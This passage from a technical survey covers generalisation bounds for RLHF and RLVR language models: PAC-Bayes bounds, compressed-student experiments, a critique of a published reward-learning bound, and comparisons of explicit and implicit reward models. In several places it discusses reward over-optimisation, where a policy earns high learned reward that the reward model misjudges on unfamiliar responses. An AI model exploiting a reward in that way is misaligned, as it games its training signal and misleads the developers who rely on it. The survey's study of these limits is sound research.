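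$$\text{error}(h) \;\le\; \text{training error}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/P(h))+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof allows each model $h$ a failure probability of $\delta P(h)$, and these add up to at most $\delta$. The bound therefore depends on the prior probability of the model that training found, not on the number of possible models. A common prior gives more weight to models with shorter descriptions. A model with a description of $C$ bits has probability about $2^{-C}$, so $\log(1/P(h))$ is about $0.69\,C$.

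If developers pretrained a language model without the comparisons, this bound counts only the bits needed to describe later changes to the model. If the changes fit into 1,000 bits, 100,000 comparisons limit the gap between training and test error to 0.06. If the description has to list 7 billion weights at 16 bits each, the limit is over 600.

A more general version draws the weights at random from a distribution $Q$ and replaces $\log(1/P(h))$ with the KL divergence between $Q$ and the prior. Tang and colleagues prove such a bound for RLHF policies. In the earlier example with 10,000 prompts and 4 responses each, the limit on sampling error rises from 0.033 for a fixed policy to 0.42 when the KL divergence is 1,000 bits. The bound still includes a term for errors in the reward model, because PAC-Bayes does not correct a wrong reward.

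*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites experiments on bandit problems in which PAC-Bayes bounds were much tighter than bounds that must hold equally for every policy. PAC-Bayes bounds help most when there are many possible policies but the good ones lie close together.

### Non-vacuous bounds for rewards that a program can check

Zhu, Alur and Kang used PAC-Bayes to obtain what they describe as the first non-vacuous bounds for a language model with billions of weights trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program scores each response, for instance by checking a mathematical answer or running tests on code.

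They started with Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, and proceeded in three stages:

1. They trained a "teacher" by reinforcement learning, using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and learns a smaller set of changes.
2. They trained a "student" on its own responses, with the teacher's token probabilities as a guide. The student could change each adapted weight matrix only through 16 numbers that multiply fixed random matrices.
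3. They rounded these numbers to five possible values, so that each takes about 2.3 bits.

The teacher can be as complex as necessary, because the bound depends only on the final student. To handle the randomness of the student's responses, the researchers represented each response as a fixed function of the prompt, the student's weights and random noise drawn in advance. The prompts and noise then act as ordinary random data that do not depend on the weights.

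The training sets contained about 439,000 to 2.5 million prompts on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy, at 95% confidence for each task, was 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's measured accuracy and within 6 to 11 points of the student's measured accuracy. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. Training the compact student directly by reinforcement learning lowered the bound by 15% on average, and standard LoRA on the same model gave vacuous bounds.

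In the three tasks other than database queries, performance was 7 to 8 points lower on new prompts than on the training prompts. According to the paper's formula, this gap corresponds to an update of roughly 6,000 to 9,000 bits, or about a kilobyte. Such a small update can produce most of the improvement, which suggests that the original model already had much of the necessary ability.

Human feedback is a harder case than RLVR, where the bound applies to the score people care about, provided the checking program is correct. RLHF trains the policy on a learned reward. The same proof could guarantee a high predicted reward on new prompts, but this would not rule out over-optimisation, because an over-optimised policy also has a high predicted reward. A useful guarantee would also have to limit the reward model's errors on the policy's own responses.

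Checking responses also takes little effort in RLVR. Zhu, Alur and Kang estimated accuracy by scoring 64 responses to each of 4,096 prompts, which would take more than 262,000 judgements if people did the scoring. With only 100,000 human comparisons, an update of 7,000 bits would put the guaranteed accuracy about 16 percentage points below the measured accuracy. Even if a reward model with an update that small could match the 72.4% accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models, its guaranteed accuracy would be about 57%, and only on comparisons like those in the training data. The RLVR bounds have a similar limit, since they apply only to new prompts from the same source as the training prompts.

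*VeriBound* (2026) applies PAC-Bayes to an intermediate case, reward models that score individual steps of reasoning and learn from the output of formal verification tools. Its bounds depend on how accurate the verification is and how much the new tasks differ from the training tasks. The paper describes the bounds as tight within a constant factor, but such bounds can still be vacuous. If the true error is 15%, for example, a bound within a factor of ten could be 150%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

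### A bound without a restricted class?

The bound for general rewards in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) relies on assumptions that restrict the reward function class, although the paper claims to derive it "without imposing restrictions on the complexity of the reward function class". The reward must be a function $r_\theta$ with $d$ weights, the weight vector must have length at most $B$, and the true reward must equal $r_{\theta^\star}$ for some allowed $\theta^\star$. The gradient of the reward with respect to the weights must have length at most $b_1$. The matrix of second derivatives must have size at most $b_2$ and must change smoothly.

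These conditions limit complexity in the usual sense. Because the gradient has length at most $b_1$, $(1+2Bb_1/\varepsilon)^d$ rewards are enough to approximate every member of the class to within $\varepsilon$. The logarithm of this number is roughly proportional to $d$, and the error bound also depends on $d$, shrinking like $\sqrt{d/n}$.

The bound also requires the comparisons to vary the gradients of the reward, just as they had to vary the features when rewards were linear. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the $i$-th reward difference at the true weights. The smallest eigenvalue $\alpha$ of $\frac1n\sum_i g_ig_i^\top$ must be positive, and Chen, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound gives no guarantee if $\alpha = 0$. But $n$ vectors span at most $n$ dimensions, so $\alpha$ is zero whenever there are fewer comparisons than weights. A reward model with 7 billion weights would need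 at least 7 billion comparisons.

Even that would not be enough for a standard transformer, which compares tokens by multiplying two sets of weights, the query weights and the key weights. If we double the query weights and halve the key weights, every reward stays the same. The gradients therefore have no component in this direction, and $\alpha$ is zero for any dataset.

For nonlinear rewards, the theorem also requires a condition on $B$ that implies $B < \alpha/(16\,b_1b_2)$. The eigenvalues add up to at most $4b_1^2$, so $\alpha$ is at most $4b_1^2/d$. Together, these bounds mean that the gradient of the reward changes by less than $b_1/(2d)$ over the whole range of allowed weights. With 84 weights, the change is less than 0.6% of the gradient's maximum length. The nonlinear case therefore covers only rewards that are almost linear in their weights.

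The theorem improves on the nonlinear bound of Zhu and colleagues, which contains a term that stays positive however many comparisons there are. For linear rewards, the improvement is smaller than the paper suggests. The paper compares the two bounds at $\lambda > 0$, but Zhu and colleagues allow $\lambda = 0$ when the comparisons vary in every direction, and their bound then also shrinks to zero as the number of comparisons grows.

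The experiment tests a method for choosing comparisons, not the bound. It uses a simulated running robot and a reward model with 84 weights. After 100 initial comparisons, the model predicted 73.4% of 10,000 preferences correctly. Adding 50 random comparisons raised this to 77.4%, while adding 50 chosen to vary the gradients more evenly raised it to 96.4%. Choosing varied comparisons clearly helped in this small problem, where the comparisons already outnumbered the weights.

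Other theories of neural reward models replace linearity with different assumptions. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the regret shrinks with the number of comparisons $N$ like

$$N^{-s/[(d+2s)(3-2a)]},$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the input, $s$ measures how smooth the true reward is, and $a$, between 0 and 1, measures how clear people's preferences are. With $s = 2$ and $a = 0.5$, 100,000 comparisons reduce this factor to 0.44 for ten inputs but only to 0.997 for 4,096. Gaur and colleagues assume "weak gradient domination", which roughly means that training cannot get stuck far from the best solution. This helps with finding good weights, but it does not explain how a network generalises from too few comparisons.

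### Explicit and implicit reward models

Razin and colleagues compare two kinds of reward model built from the same language model. An explicit reward model has the usual linear last layer, while an implicit one is the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ that direct preference optimisation fits. They trained both kinds on the same comparisons, using six language models of roughly 1 to 8 billion weights and three random seeds for each.

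One training set, UltraFeedback, consists of general chat, and the other, RewardMATH, of mathematics. For the chat models, the researchers tested responses from the same source, the same responses after paraphrasing or translation into French or Spanish, and responses about mathematics and code. The average accuracies were:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
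| Chat | Reworded or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues explain why implicit models have trouble with new wording. An explicit model gives similar rewards to responses with similar features, even if they have no words in common. An implicit model has to raise the probabilities of particular tokens. If people prefer "Yes" to "No", training makes "Yes" more likely, which can take probability away from "Certainly". In a simplified case with fixed features and one-token responses, they prove that an implicit model stays at chance for pairs of tokens it has not seen, while an explicit model can order them correctly if its features are good.

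A small experiment shows an extreme version of this. The researchers wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both reached 100% accuracy on the original responses. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, but the implicit models fell to about 2%, so they nearly always preferred disagreement.

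An implicit model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, which can be harder. This is evidence against another explanation, that the model has to learn to write them. Razin and colleagues tested this by training models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model recognised them with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one, but could not generate a single correct cycle.

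Explicit models trained on chat scored ten points lower than implicit models on mathematics and code, so they are not better on all unfamiliar data. The theory does not explain this result. The choice of training data can also matter more than the kind of model. Both kinds reached 97% on mathematics but were close to chance on chat and code, so high accuracy on one source did not guarantee high accuracy on another.

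*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) also finds that explicit reward models predict better on familiar data. A model that scores whole responses was more accurate on held-out comparisons than one that adds up scores for individual tokens. The implicit reward from direct preference optimisation was less accurate than both.

### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

The unfamiliar responses that matter most in RLHF are those the new policy produces. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) measured a reward model's accuracy on these responses, using a second reward model in place of human judges. The researchers paired responses from RLHF training with the initial model's responses to the same prompts, and separated out the pairs with "unsupported" responses, which contain tokens that the policy that generated the training data would be unlikely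 to produce. In three training runs, the reward model ordered 58%, 62% and 59% of these pairs correctly, markedly fewer than when the responses were supported.

Average accuracy on a benchmark can hide such failures. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that scores on its benchmark are a good guide to a reward model's performance in best-of-$n$ sampling. For RLHF training, it concludes that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for good results, because they also depend on the training set-up. It therefore recommends that developers apply the method behind a high-scoring reward model in their own set-up instead of just using the finished model.

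*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports that even in best-of-$n$ sampling, higher accuracy on preferences need not lead to better selection. Retraining the reward model on verified outputs of the policy made it better at selecting image captions but less accurate on the benchmark. The most useful training examples came from the policy's own errors, which a fixed set of comparisons may not contain.
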